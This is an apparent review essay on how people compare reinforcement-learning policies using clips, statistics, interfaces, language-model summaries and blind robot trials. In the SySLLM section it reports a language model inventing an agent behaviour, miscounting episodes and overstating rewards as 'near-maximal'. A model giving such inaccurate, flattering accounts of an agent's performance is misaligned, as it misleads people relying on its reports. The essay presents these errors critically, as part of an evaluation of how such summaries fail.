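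The bank's six policies also form only 15 pairs, so many participants must have judged the same ones. Each pair presumably has one contrast board, so the whole contrast-board group saw at most 15 different boards. Another bank of policies might produce much less revealing boards.

### Right about the board, wrong about the policy

People who saw the same board accepted 58% of the harmful updates, though they may not have misjudged what they saw. The selection rule fits the new policy to corrections made on the feedback board, so an update tends to help more there than elsewhere. In the notice-only group, updates improved the agent's score on the feedback board 74% of the time, but its average over the 18 boards only 65% of the time. A careful viewer would therefore have accepted some updates that looked good on the feedback board but were harmful overall.

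Which display is better also depends on where the agent will be used. A commuter who takes the same road every day needs to know which policy is better on that road, while someone who drives all over the country needs to know which is better in general.

A contrast board can also mislead, because it is a single, extreme board. In the invented cases below, each number is the new policy's score minus the old policy's, and the feedback board is one of the 18.

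| Case | Feedback board | Each of 16 other boards | Last board | Average | Same board favours | Contrast board favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0 | −6 | −0.17 | New policy (wrong) | Old policy (right) |
| B | +3 | −1 | −1 | −0.78 | New policy (wrong) | New policy (wrong) |
| C | +1 | +1 | −12 | +0.28 | New policy (right) | Old policy (wrong) |

The contrast board works in case A, where the policies differ on only two boards and the larger difference decides the average. In case B, the feedback board happens to have the largest difference, so both displays make a harmful update look good. In case C, one disaster hides a small improvement everywhere else, although a cautious user might want to know about the disaster and still reject the update.

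Solomon and colleagues don't report how often the contrast board favoured the policy that was worse on average. They acknowledge that their way of choosing the board may not work in other environments. Showing the average difference next to the video, or adding a second board where the difference is typical, would help viewers see how far an extreme case is from typical.

### The score behind the contrast board

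To find the contrast board, the system has to run both policies on all 18 candidate boards and score them with the true scoring rule. It could therefore calculate both averages and tell the participant that the old policy scores 9.8 on average and the new one 9.1 (invented figures). Participants knew the scoring rule, so they would have understood the comparison. No group received these averages, so the experiment doesn't show that a video of the contrast board is better than giving participants the averages.

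People who are told the scores wouldn't necessarily choose the policy with the better one. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large experiments on whether people's trust in a predictive model depends on its stated accuracy and on the accuracy they observe in use. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites those experiments as showing that observed accuracy can strongly influence trust. A participant who reads that the new policy is worse but watches it play very well on one board might therefore keep it. Still, stating the score is the obvious baseline for this experiment, and it takes almost no work to add.

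If a system has the true scoring rule, it doesn't need corrections, because it can pick the best of the six policies before the first round. Corrections are useful when the system has incomplete information about what the user wants. Solomon and colleagues have this situation in mind, since they define the better policy as the one with the higher expected reward under the user's own preferences. But then the system can't calculate which board has the largest difference in score under those preferences.

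A system that doesn't already know which policy is better would need another way to choose boards. DISAGREEMENTS uses the policies' own Q-values, which can be wrong. A system could also choose the board where the two policies take the most different paths and let the user decide which path is better. Or the developer may know some of what matters, such as crashes and travel time, but not how a particular passenger weighs them. The system could then choose boards where the policies differ greatly on either measure and let the passenger decide which policy they prefer. The experiment tested none of these methods, so its result is best read as showing what a well-chosen board can do when the system already knows the answer.

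### Do people assume that an update is an improvement?

Solomon and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes on harmful updates to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. This assumption is often correct, since accepting every update in the notice-only group would have been right 65% of the time by the general measure. It becomes a bias only if people keep it despite evidence against it.

Their experiment doesn't measure this tendency directly. The notice-only group saw no videos, so their choices could have revealed it, but the system adopted every update for them. Their "choice accuracy" is therefore just the share of updates that helped. The contrast-board group did significantly better than this (p < 0.0001), which shows that people with a good video can beat a rule of always accepting. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the video and how much from being able to refuse.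 A group that read the notice and then accepted or rejected the update would have separated the two.

On local judgements, even the same-board group, who had watched both policies on the board they were judging, didn't clearly beat always accepting the update (p = 0.088). When three quarters of updates help, there is little room to improve on always accepting, so a display has to be good at revealing the few harmful ones.

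Solomon and colleagues support the claim that people tend to prefer a new version over an old one partly with research on automation bias, a related but different tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Blanding (2022), in *Latest Isn't Always Greatest*, describes more closely related consumer experiments in which Ximena Garcia-Rada and her co-authors varied only the label on a product. When people chose between a selfie stick that extends to 24 inches and one that extends to 16, 15% picked the shorter one, compared with about 31% when its label called it newer.

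In another experiment, people who played a video game labelled "version 5" enjoyed it more and reported fewer bugs than people who played the identical game labelled "version 2". Garcia-Rada and her co-authors call this the revision bias. The abstract of their 2019 working paper, which appears in National Affairs' *Department of Duh*, reports nine studies of it. The effect is real but limited, since more than two thirds of people still chose the longer stick.

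*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) cites earlier work suggesting that novices may similarly expect an AI model to correct its errors and improve by itself. In the paper's experiments, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with advice from a model. An update then changed the model's explanations but not its recommendations. People noticed the new explanations, but there was no reliable evidence that the change made them follow the advice more or less often.

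People may not realize that a model has changed unless someone tells them. Mohanty and colleagues asked 252 people to use facial recognition to search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and each search randomly used either a model from 2017 or a much more accurate one from 2021. After every search but the first, people said whether the model was the same as before. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't.

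The portrait usually changed between searches too, so people couldn't tell whether different results were due to the model or the photo. They were still somewhat sensitive to quality. Without knowing which model was which, they gave the newer one an average accuracy rating of 33.6 and the older one 18.3, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Mohanty and colleagues also had ten regular users of a photo-identification website keep a diary for two weeks while they switched between the same two models, now labelled old and new. Seven of them generally favoured the new one. The label could have influenced them, but the new model was better, so their preference is weak evidence of bias.

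A result from Honeycutt and colleagues fits the assumption less well. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photos in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. Some participants corrected the boxes and were told that the system would use their corrections to update itself between rounds. Others only marked each result as right or wrong. There was no system, and the researchers had scripted the accuracy to rise from 70% to 90%, stay at 80%, or fall from 90% to 70%.

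Whichever script they saw, people who made corrections reported no more improvement than those who didn't, gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. The first result counts against the idea that people believe their own feedback helps. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing errors made the errors easier to remember.

Participants also noticed whether accuracy was rising or falling, although they were better at noticing a rise. Ratings of change differed by 1.37 standard deviations between the rising and constant scripts, but by only 0.50 between the constant and falling ones. The results may differ from the grid experiment's because people could see when a box missed a face, whereas they couldn't judge a policy's average over 18 boards by watching it on one. The assumption that updates help probably has the most influence when people can't observe performance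 themselves.

### Letting the agent play for money

After five rounds, the contrast-board group had the best agents, with final policies averaging 9.77 points over the 18 boards, against 9.02 for the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 for the notice-only group (p < 0.0001). The 0.75-point lead over the random-board group is modest, worth less than half a green ball. The lead over the notice-only group is larger, but those participants had to take every harmful update.

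Solomon and colleagues then measured trust through delegation. Participants chose whether the agent or they themselves would play the next game, and they received a bonus in proportion to the score. Money makes this more convincing than a questionnaire about what people would do, because someone who trusts a bad agent loses part of the bonus, and so does someone who refuses a good one. (The bonus was at most £1, so the stakes were low.)

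The contrast-board group delegated most often, but the evidence is weak. One-sided tests gave p = 0.02 against the random board, p = 0.068 against the same board and p = 0.078 against the notice. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values, leaving only the first below 0.05. More delegation makes sense here because this group had the best agents on average, but delegating helps a person only if the agent plays better than they do.

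On average, participants in every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equal skill, the average rating was 3.64 in the contrast-board group, 3.13 in the same-board group and 3.09 in the notice-only group. Solomon and colleagues had deliberately made the agent's mistakes easy to spot so that people could correct them. Participants who expected to outscore the agent were right to keep the controls, however well they understood the latest update.

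A better sign of appropriate trust is that, within the contrast-board group, people who delegated had better agents than people who didn't (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no significant difference. But a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the paper reports no test of that. The paper also doesn't compare each agent's score with the participant's own, which would show directly whether people delegated when they should have. The practice games could have supplied a rough estimate of each person's skill.

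Average satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the displays, at 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the contrast board and 4.61 for the random board. On one item, about whether the explanations helped people see how their feedback had changed the agent, the same board scored higher than the contrast board (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042). That rating was fair, because a replay of the corrected game is the clearest way to see what the corrections did. But a developer who used it to choose a display would have picked the same board, which led people to accept most of the harmful updates.

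## Behaviour statistics compared with video clips

Participants did not see the score in the Pac-Man clips, the crash rates in the highway study, or the two averages in the update experiment. A commuter would normally look at such figures first, so it matters whether people judge policies better from numbers than from videos.

A *performance statistic* measures how well a policy does, such as its win rate, crash rate or average score. A *behaviour statistic* records what the policy does, such as how often it brakes, how much time it spends in each part of a maze or how often it meets a ghost. Computing a performance statistic requires a rule for what counts as good, while a behaviour statistic can be computed from a log alone, leaving readers to judge the behaviour themselves. That suits passengers who want different things from a car, but readers must then work out whether frequent braking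 is a good sign.

The comparison between policies A and B on the six-square grid depends heavily on what the log counts. The table covers one episode from each of the four corners.

| Statistic | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Moves left, right and up | 2, 2 and 1 | 2, 2 and 1 |
| Visits to the top left and top right corners | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Falls into the pit | 1 | 1 |
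| Falls after starting in the bottom left | 0 | 1 |
| Falls after starting in the bottom right | 1 | 0 |

The two policies make each move equally often, although they fail in opposite places. The visits to the top corners show that the policies behave differently, but not which one to prefer. Only the last two rows help someone who always starts in the bottom left, and to get those rows a person would have to think of counting falls separately for each starting square.

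### Logged data about Ms. Pac-Man agents

*Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024) tested data displays against video. The research comes from Pierson's master's thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*. Pierson trained eight agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with DQN, a method in which a neural network learns to estimate Q-values.

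To make the videos, Pierson used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that tries to avoid showing similar clips, and altered it to also collect a broad range of data about how the agents interacted with the game. These data can draw on all of the play, including what the algorithm would otherwise discard. In the original HIGHLIGHTS experiments, for example, the agent played 50 games, but the viewer saw only five clips of 40 states each.

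The user study had 232 participants. Each answered questions about two agents from a set of four, using a video summary, a display built from the logged data, or both. Each person was in only one of these three conditions. The questions fell into four groups:

| What people had to do | What they needed to know |
|---|---|
| Predict an agent's next move | How it acts in one particular situation |
| Identify the regions important to it | Which parts of the maze affect its play |
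| Identify the risks to it | What tends to go wrong |
| Assess its overall capabilities | How well it plays in general |

The displays built from logged data led to more correct answers about the agents and their strategies, but Pierson also found that which explanation helped more depended on the context.

Part of the advantage of behaviour statistics probably comes from summarizing many games. If an agent dies in a particular corridor in 30 of 50 games, a count can show that, while a clip of one death looks the same whether the agent died there once or 30 times. Amir and Amir had recognized this weakness in their own clips.

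But the data displays differed from the videos in both format and coverage, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Testing a display of figures computed only from the five clips would separate the two effects. If people did as well with those figures as with figures from all the games, the benefit would come from having the counting done for them, but if they did worse, it would come from the extra games.

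The questions may also have favoured statistics. People who are asked which regions matter to an agent can nearly read the answer off a map of where it spends its time. The reward bars in Septon and colleagues' study gave people the same advantage when they had to say which reward an agent preferred. Predicting an agent's next move from a statistic is harder, because an agent that goes left 40% of the time overall might always go left at one junction and never at another.

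Only the questions about overall capability come close to asking which agent to choose. A participant could identify the main risk to each of two agents and still not know which one scores higher. So the study is good evidence that logged data helps people understand agents, but weaker evidence that it helps them choose more accurately.

### Trusting the answer and getting it right

Pierson found that people's reported trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with their performance, and concluded that researchers should measure trust and effectiveness separately. Trust in an assessment is closer to the confidence measured in other experiments than to trust in a policy. The result therefore agrees with the HIGHLIGHTS experiments, where better clips often made people more accurate without making them more confident.

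It is weaker evidence about appropriate trust, because someone can be unsure of their answers about a Pac-Man agent and still sensibly decline to bet money on it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns about mixing up such measures and suggests that confusion between trust and reliance may be one reason research on transparency has been so inconclusive.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that researchers testing whether an explanation improves trust must vary how trustworthy the system is, then check that trust rises for the good system and falls for the bad one. Two Pac-Man agents of clearly different skill would allow this test.

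In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, a position paper with the same lead author as the Pac-Man study, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) went further and argued that short experiments shouldn't measure trust at all. They thought trust should grow as people use a system that works, and that an explanation designed to maximize trust could hide what the system can really do. They recommended measuring whether an explanation helps people do a task. When the task is choosing between models, participants would see two models' decisions, with or without explanations, and say which model will do better on a test set they haven't seen.

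Their preferred experiment randomly assigns some people to do the task without the explanation. The Pac-Man study compared video, data and both together, so it shows which display worked better but not how much either helped compared with, say, watching an unselected recording.

Davis and colleagues also recommend measuring how well the machine does alone. For performance statistics, that baseline is a program that picks the policy with the higher average score. If the average is reliable and measures what the user wants, a person shown the statistics can do no better than the program. Showing people the evidence is worthwhile when the average is too noisy, when it leaves out something they care about, or when they will use the policy in conditions different from those in which it was scored.

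### How much driving separates two crash rates

Noise is a serious problem for the two highway policies, which crashed once per 700 and once per 640 steps. Treat each step as an independent chance of a crash, with probabilities $p_1=1/700$ and $p_2=1/640$. The standard formula for the number of steps *n* needed from each policy is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

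The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a test of two equally safe policies would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The squared sum is about 7.85.
2. The bracket is 0.001427 + 0.001560 = 0.002987.
3. The difference between the crash rates is 0.000134, and its square is about 1.79 × 10⁻⁸.
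4. So *n* is 7.85 × 0.002987 / (1.79 × 10⁻⁸), or about 1.3 million steps for each policy.

A buyer who only wants to pick the better policy doesn't need statistical significance. The last column below shows how often a buyer would choose correctly by always picking the policy with fewer recorded crashes, and tossing a coin if the counts are equal.

| Steps per policy | Expected crashes, better policy | Expected crashes, worse policy | Choice accuracy |
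|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 14 | 16 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 143 | 156 | 78% |
| 1,300,000 | 1,857 | 2,031 | 99.7% |

If the simulator ran at ten steps per second (an assumed speed), the first row would be a one-minute recording of each car. Choosing a policy by counting crashes in these recordings is hardly better than guessing, and 42% of the better policy's recordings would contain no crash, compared with 39% of the worse policy's. Watching 1.3 million steps would take 36 hours per policy. No viewer will do that, but a computer can run both policies for that many steps and report two numbers.

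The second row shows why a figure should come with the number of steps behind it, or with a range. Crash counts of 14 and 16 after 10,000 steps differ by 14%, but a test on that much driving would detect the real difference between the policies only about 6% of the time. In roughly 37% of such tests, the better policy would record more crashes.

Real crashes are not independent. If they came in pairs, because heavy traffic that causes one soon causes another, the counts would vary more and the test would need 2.6 million steps.

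A developer can also reduce the noise by testing both policies in the same traffic. If an unavoidable crash happens to both cars once every 800 steps, those crashes cancel when the developer subtracts one count from the other. That leaves about 18 avoidable crashes per 100,000 steps for the better policy and 31 for the worse, and the number of steps needed falls to about 215,000.

### What the crash rate leaves out

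Even with unlimited driving, no one could tell from the two crash rates that the worse policy fails in a few simple situations that the better one handles. Suppose that 5% of the steps in testing are in simple traffic and 95% are in dense traffic. In 100,000 steps, the better policy crashes 143 times, always in dense traffic. The worse policy crashes 136 times in dense traffic and 20 times in simple traffic. The totals match the real crash rates, but the split between simple and dense traffic is invented.

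| Where the car will drive | Crashes per 100,000 steps, better policy | Crashes per 100,000 steps, worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in testing | 143 | 156 |
| Half simple traffic, half dense | 75 | 272 |
| Dense traffic only | 151 | 143 |

The policy with the worse average has 9% more crashes overall, but more than three times as many for a commuter on a quiet road. A commuter who drives only in dense traffic should slightly prefer it.

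Splitting the figure by situation fixes this. In 40,000 steps, about 2,000 would involve simple traffic, where the worse policy would be expected to crash eight times and the better one not at all. The worse policy has about an 80% chance of crashing at least six times there, and six crashes to none is significant at the 5% level. The right breakdown therefore shows the important difference with about a thirtieth of the driving that the overall rates require.

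It is hard to know which breakdown of the statistics to ask for. A developer who tries twenty of them on two equally safe policies should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level by chance. Clips can help by suggesting a specific event to count, such as a car hitting a lone slow vehicle on an empty road. The developer can then count these crashes in new driving runs to see whether the one in the clip was typical or a fluke.

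No breakdown covers a situation that never came up in testing. An event that happens once in a million steps on average has a 27% chance of never occurring in 1.3 million steps of testing. The resulting crash rate would look just as precise as one that included it. Behaviour statistics have the same limit, since they can't show how a car behaves around cyclists if it never encountered one in testing.

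### An interface with both figures and examples

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, an interface that lets people move between statistics and individual situations. Bar charts show how often the policy takes each action and receives each reward. Another panel shows every state as a dot, coloured by the chosen action, with similar states close together. A list ranks states by how critical they are, using the formula from Huang and colleagues (the best action's Q-value minus the average). Clicking a state shows the path the agent takes from there, with an animation if the task has a physical layout.

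Users can also ask three kinds of question. To answer them, the system trains a decision tree to copy the policy, using every state and the action the policy takes in it. The trees for the three test tasks agreed with the policy in at least 99% of states.

- *Why take this action?* The system follows the tree's branches to the state and lists the conditions along the way.
- *Why not take another action?* It finds the most similar state in which the policy does take the other action, and shows the conditions for both.
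- *When does the agent take this action?* It shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states.

A pie chart next to each answer shows how many states the answer applies to, which a clip of a single event does not show.

One of the test tasks, StackBot, shows why the combination is useful. A robot on a four-by-four grid has to bring two boxes to a goal. It can carry both at once, but its policy is to carry only one at a time. A count of pick-ups wouldn't expose this, because the robot picks up two boxes either way. In a worked example by Mishra and colleagues, an imaginary user watches the robot's path and notices it passing a box that it had room for. He asks why it moved east instead of picking up the box, and then asks when it picks up boxes at all. The answer is a rule covering all the states: the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. This tells him that the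 behaviour he saw in one run is general.

The pie chart can still mislead, because it counts states and not visits. If the robot spends most of its time in three states, the rule that covers them gets a much smaller slice than a rule that covers 300 states the robot almost never enters. Lee's impact score avoids this problem by including how often the agent reaches a state.

Behaviour statistics can also have the same selection problem as clips when a task has too many states to list. For a policy that recommends HIV drugs, Mishra and colleagues used the importance formula from HIGHLIGHTS to keep the 568 most important states that the agent encountered. Charts based on those states show what the policy does when its choice matters most by its own estimate, which may be quite different from what it does for the typical patient.

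Mishra and colleagues tested PolicyExplainer on ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning. The students also used a system that answered the same questions in text, and they rated PolicyExplainer's explanations easier to understand, easier to process and better at increasing their trust (p < 0.005 on each). Some gave up on the text answers, which were long and hard to follow. Three HIV researchers also found PolicyExplainer easier to use, and one noticed from the panel of dots that the policy gave similar drugs to similar patients.

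These ratings don't show that anyone understood the policies correctly. Students told the experimenter when they thought they understood an explanation, but their understanding wasn't tested. The study also included no deliberately bad policy, so an interface that made people trust any policy would have received equally good trust ratings.

PolicyExplainer also shows one policy at a time. To help users choose between two policies, it could show their charts side by side and let users click on the largest difference to see examples. If one car brakes hard three times as often as the other, the examples would show whether it is braking for pedestrians or for shadows.

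## Written descriptions of a policy produced by a language model

Someone who studies a chart of braking counts or watches five clips still has to work out how the car drives in general. An accurate sentence such as "it overtakes only when the next lane is empty" saves them that step. In *From Actions to Words*, Sahar Admoni, Assaf Hallak, Yftah Ziser, Omer Ben-Porat and Ofra Amir present SySLLM, a system in which a large language model writes such a description from a log of the policy's behaviour. They compared its descriptions with ones written by experts and with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Most people preferred the text to the clips, but the text didn't make them clearly better at recognizing an agent.

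### From a log to a description

The main test task is Unlock, a small grid world in which an agent has to find a key and open a locked door within 70 steps. The agent sees only the squares near it. It earns a reward close to 1 for opening the door quickly, less for opening it slowly and nothing for failing. SySLLM describes a policy for this task as follows:

1. A translator turns each observation into words, such as "a locked door ahead and a key to the left", and does the same for each action. For Unlock, the translator is a set of hand-written rules.
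2. The policy plays 50 episodes. The system logs the sentences in order, along with the reward so far.
3. The system puts the log into a prompt that also explains the task. The prompt asks for recurring behaviour, ways of handling obstacles, the agent's field of vision, and figures such as success rates and numbers of steps.
4. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes several candidate summaries, which differ because its output is partly random.
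5. A second model converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system averages these lists and keeps the candidate at the median distance from the average.

In symbols, if $\phi(T_i)$ is the list of numbers for candidate $T_i$ and there are *K* candidates, the system calculates

$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(T_i),\qquad d_i=\lVert \phi(T_i)-c\rVert,$$

and keeps the candidate whose distance $d_i$ has a rank closest to *K*/2. With ten candidates, that is the fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues chose the middle of the ranking because candidates near the average capture broad regularities, while those further away contain more specific detail.

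This step protects against choosing an unusual summary, but it doesn't check any summary against the log. If all ten summaries contain the same mistake, the chosen one will too. If only one summary mentions a rare but dangerous behavior, it may be rejected because it differs from the rest.

Some logs are too long for the language model to read at once. For Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the system therefore summarized parts of the log and then summarized the summaries. The reader learns about a single bad episode only if every round of summaries includes it.

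### Three agents that look for a key

The researchers used three Unlock agents. They trained two of them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the third acts at random.

| Agent | What it sees or does | Success rate | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Sees an area of 7 × 7 squares | 0.93 | 20 |
| Short-sighted | Sees an area of 3 × 3 squares | 0.77 | 44 |
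| Random | Picks every action at random | 0.00 | 70 |

According to its summary, the goal-directed agent "consistently turns towards the nearest key or door". The short-sighted agent follows the wall on its right until something blocks it. The random agent repeatedly opens and closes doors, and picks up keys then drops them. These descriptions are useful, as a viewer might need many clips to work out that the short-sighted agent follows the right-hand wall.

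Other parts of the summaries are less useful for comparing the agents. The summaries describe both trained agents as dealing with keys and doors "efficiently" or "effectively". But failed episodes last 70 steps, so the averages in the table imply that the goal-directed agent needs about 16 steps when it succeeds and the short-sighted agent about 37. A reader who saw only the second summary could easily think that 37 steps was good.

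The texts are even less helpful about field of vision, the main difference in how the two agents were built. They describe the short-sighted agent's decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision", and the full summary of the goal-directed agent uses the same words and recommends giving that agent a wider view. The prompt had instructed the model to work out the field of vision, so it had to write something about it for every agent. Both descriptions may be true, since neither agent sees the whole grid, but they don't show readers that one agent sees farther than the other.

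### How often experts agreed

To check the summaries, the researchers recruited graduate students who had trained agents. For each agent, three of these students watched a two-minute video and wrote their own descriptions, following nearly the same instructions as the language model. The researchers split all the descriptions into individual claims and matched them, giving half a point for a partial match.

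*Recall* is the share of an expert's claims that the generated summary also contains. *Precision* is the share of the summary's claims that an expert accepts, including claims the expert hadn't thought of. Across eight agents, both averaged 0.84. Average precision ranged from 0.77 for an agent dodging moving obstacles to 0.93 for a random Crafter agent.

A precision of 0.84 means that a summary with 13 claims loses about two points for claims that experts rejected or only partly accepted. Admoni and colleagues consider this a low rate of invention. It is low enough for a general impression, but a passenger would want to know which claims were affected. For example, all three experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The agent has no action for checking walls, so the language model probably based the claim on what it had learned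 about how careful navigators behave.

The precision figure depends on what the experts had seen. The summaries covered 50 episodes, while the experts watched two minutes of video, so they might reject a true claim about something they hadn't seen or accept a false one because it sounded reasonable. The experts' own descriptions also varied a lot, so the same summary of the goal-directed agent covered 50% of one expert's claims and 92% of another's.

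More importantly for someone choosing a policy, neither precision nor recall measures whether a claim distinguishes one policy from another. "The agent avoids walls" may be true of every competent agent. A summary made entirely of such claims could have perfect precision, and perfect recall if the experts wrote the same things, but it would not help anyone choose.

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and a current model might well make fewer mistakes. But identifying how one agent differs from another would still not raise its score on these measures.

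### Preferred, but no more accurate

For the user study, the researchers recruited 200 people on Prolific and kept the answers of 192. Each person first watched two minutes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent, then rated a text summary and a set of clips of that agent. Participants rated the text higher on all eight questions, including those on clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% said it reflected the agent's behaviour better than the clips did.

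The average strength of preference was 5.97 out of 7, with 4 as the neutral point. This probably measures how strongly people favoured the format they picked. If the scale had run from clips to text, the quarter who preferred clips would have pulled the average below 5.97 unless almost everyone else had answered 7.

The clips may not have shown HIGHLIGHTS-DIV at its best. That method ranks moments by their Q-values, which PPO doesn't learn, and an agent that acts at random has no value estimates at all, so the clips must have been chosen using some substitute. But they came from 300 episodes, six times as many as the text, and each summary had 20 clips.

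In a second task, people saw either a text or a set of clips and had to pick the matching agent from three videos of about 20 seconds each. They did this for all three agents. The researchers plotted the accuracy for each agent and reported test statistics instead of percentages. Those statistics fit the following results exactly, with 93 people reading text and 99 watching clips:

| Agent to identify | Correct with text | Correct with clips | p-value |
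|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 84% | 90% | 0.31 |
| Random | 53% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Short-sighted | 75% | 69% | 0.39 |

(This assumes that the reported odds ratios put text first, as the comparison of confidence seems to do. Otherwise the two columns of percentages swap places.)

People did better with either format than the 33% expected from guessing. The results show only that there was no clear difference between the formats, although Admoni and colleagues say people did equally well or better with the text. Each format was six or seven points ahead on at least one agent. On the two harder questions, a study with groups of this size would detect a real difference of ten points only about 30% of the time.

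The random agent was the hardest to identify, which is surprising because it never opens the door. Familiarity may explain part of this, since everyone had already spent several minutes on one of the other two agents and nobody had seen the random one. Twenty seconds may also be too short to tell an agent that acts at random from one that is lost.

People who read the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate. Confidence was also a poor indicator of accuracy with the Pac-Man clips.

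### Recognizing an agent and choosing one

If people can match a summary to a video of the agent, the summary contains at least one recognizable feature of that agent. This is a reasonable minimum, because a summary that fits every agent equally well can't help anyone choose. The test also rules out summaries that are completely wrong.

But people can recognize a policy without judging how good it is. Suppose one self-driving car keeps to the right-hand lane and another keeps to the middle. A reader told this could match the cars to their videos without learning which one crashes more. Similarly, the rule about the right-hand wall makes the short-sighted agent easy to recognize, but a reader needs to know more about the grid to tell whether following the wall is a good strategy.

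A person can also choose well without being able to recognize either agent. If one summary gives a success rate of 93% and the other 77%, someone who couldn't match either summary to a video could still choose easily. The study therefore doesn't measure choice accuracy, and a good result on its matching task wouldn't guarantee accurate choices. It also doesn't measure appropriate trust, because no one had to rely on an agent.

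Prediction is a more demanding test of a description, because readers need to know what the agent does in a particular situation and vague praise does not help. Yang (2026), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained a language model to explain agents' decisions and found that its explanations helped both people and language models predict the true decisions more accurately than explanations from standard training methods did. However, someone could correctly predict that two cars will both brake late without knowing which one brakes later.

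### When the text contains the score

SySLLM gives the language model a log that includes rewards and explicitly prompts it for performance figures. The summary of the goal-directed agent reports episodes of 15 to 25 steps and "near-maximal" rewards. The text therefore includes performance statistics, which the clips don't provide. If people preferred the text for that reason, adding a line of figures under the clips might have removed much of the preference.

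Such figures would nearly be enough to choose between the two trained agents. A program that picked the agent that opened the door more often in 50 episodes would be right about 99% of the time. A fair test of the description would give all participants those counts and measure whether the text improves their choices further. Another group could read the text without its figures.

Language models also report scores poorly. The range of 15 to 25 steps fits the data, but "near-maximal" is generous for an average reward of 0.73 over all episodes and about 0.79 over successful ones. The full summary also refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers describe a log of 50. The model probably reported the step limit, 70, as the number of episodes. Ordinary code can count episodes and successes exactly and insert the results, so the language model only has to describe the policy's habits.

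### What the translator leaves out

The language model receives only the translator's sentences, not the game itself. If a driving log recorded the positions of cyclists but not how dark it was, a model summarizing the log could not report that the car fails to brake for cyclists at dusk. It might instead write that the car "sometimes brakes late for cyclists", which is true but doesn't help a passenger decide when to take over.

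A language model can also draw a conclusion from the translator's wording that seems to come from the agent's behaviour. The translator describes only what the agent can see, so the short-sighted agent's log mentions only nearby objects. The model could infer short sight from those descriptions alone, even if the agent ignored everything it saw.

Writing rules for keys and doors is easy because the simulator provides the location of every object. For real traffic, the researchers suggest using models that turn images into text. Those models make mistakes, and if one leaves a pedestrian out of the log, a dangerous manoeuvre would look normal in the summary.

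### Whether the description is true

A description is *faithful* if it reflects what the policy does. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues also require explanations to represent the factors behind an agent's decisions. SySLLM's log can support claims about behaviour, but it contains nothing from inside the neural network, so any reasons in the text are the language model's guesses. Readers may not notice that these are guesses. One participant preferred the text because the agent seemed to turn corners at random and "The summary explains why."

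If a description gives the wrong reason for an agent's behavior, it may mislead people once conditions change. An agent that has learned to follow the right-hand wall will still do so in a new building, but one that has learned to turn right at a few familiar corners may not.

Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations become more abstract and fluent. The claim that an agent turns towards the nearest key is easy to check against a log. The full summary also attributes "good spatial awareness" to the goal-directed agent, and it is hard to say what observation would disprove this.

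One remedy is to convert the text into rules that a program can test. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) presents a method that extracts rules from textual explanations and evaluates whether they are correct. For Unlock, a program could find every logged state with a key in view and count how often each agent turned or moved towards it. If the goal-directed agent did so in 95% of those states and the short-sighted agent in 94% (invented numbers), the claim that the goal-directed agent heads for visible keys would be accurate but nearly useless for telling the two agents apart.

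SySLLM describes one policy at a time, and Admoni and her co-authors list comparative summaries as future work. A language model that read both agents' logs together could avoid describing them in the same words. It might also report differences that don't exist, because the prompt asks for differences. Giving it two logs from the same policy would show how often that happens.

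## Running or playing with both policies before choosing

A person or a program chooses what to include in clips, statistics and descriptions. People who can run both policies on their own tasks don't depend on that selection, and they see how each attempt turns out. The commuter could do this by taking a few rides with each service.

### Blind trials on real robots

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, organized such trials for seven general-purpose robot policies. Each policy takes camera images and a written instruction, and moves a robot arm. Evaluators at seven universities used the same model of arm on a movable table. A trial goes as follows:

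1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and hides their names.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as putting a cup in a bowl.
3. Policy A attempts the task. The evaluator then restores the scene as closely as possible, and policy B attempts it.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy they prefer and explains why in writing.

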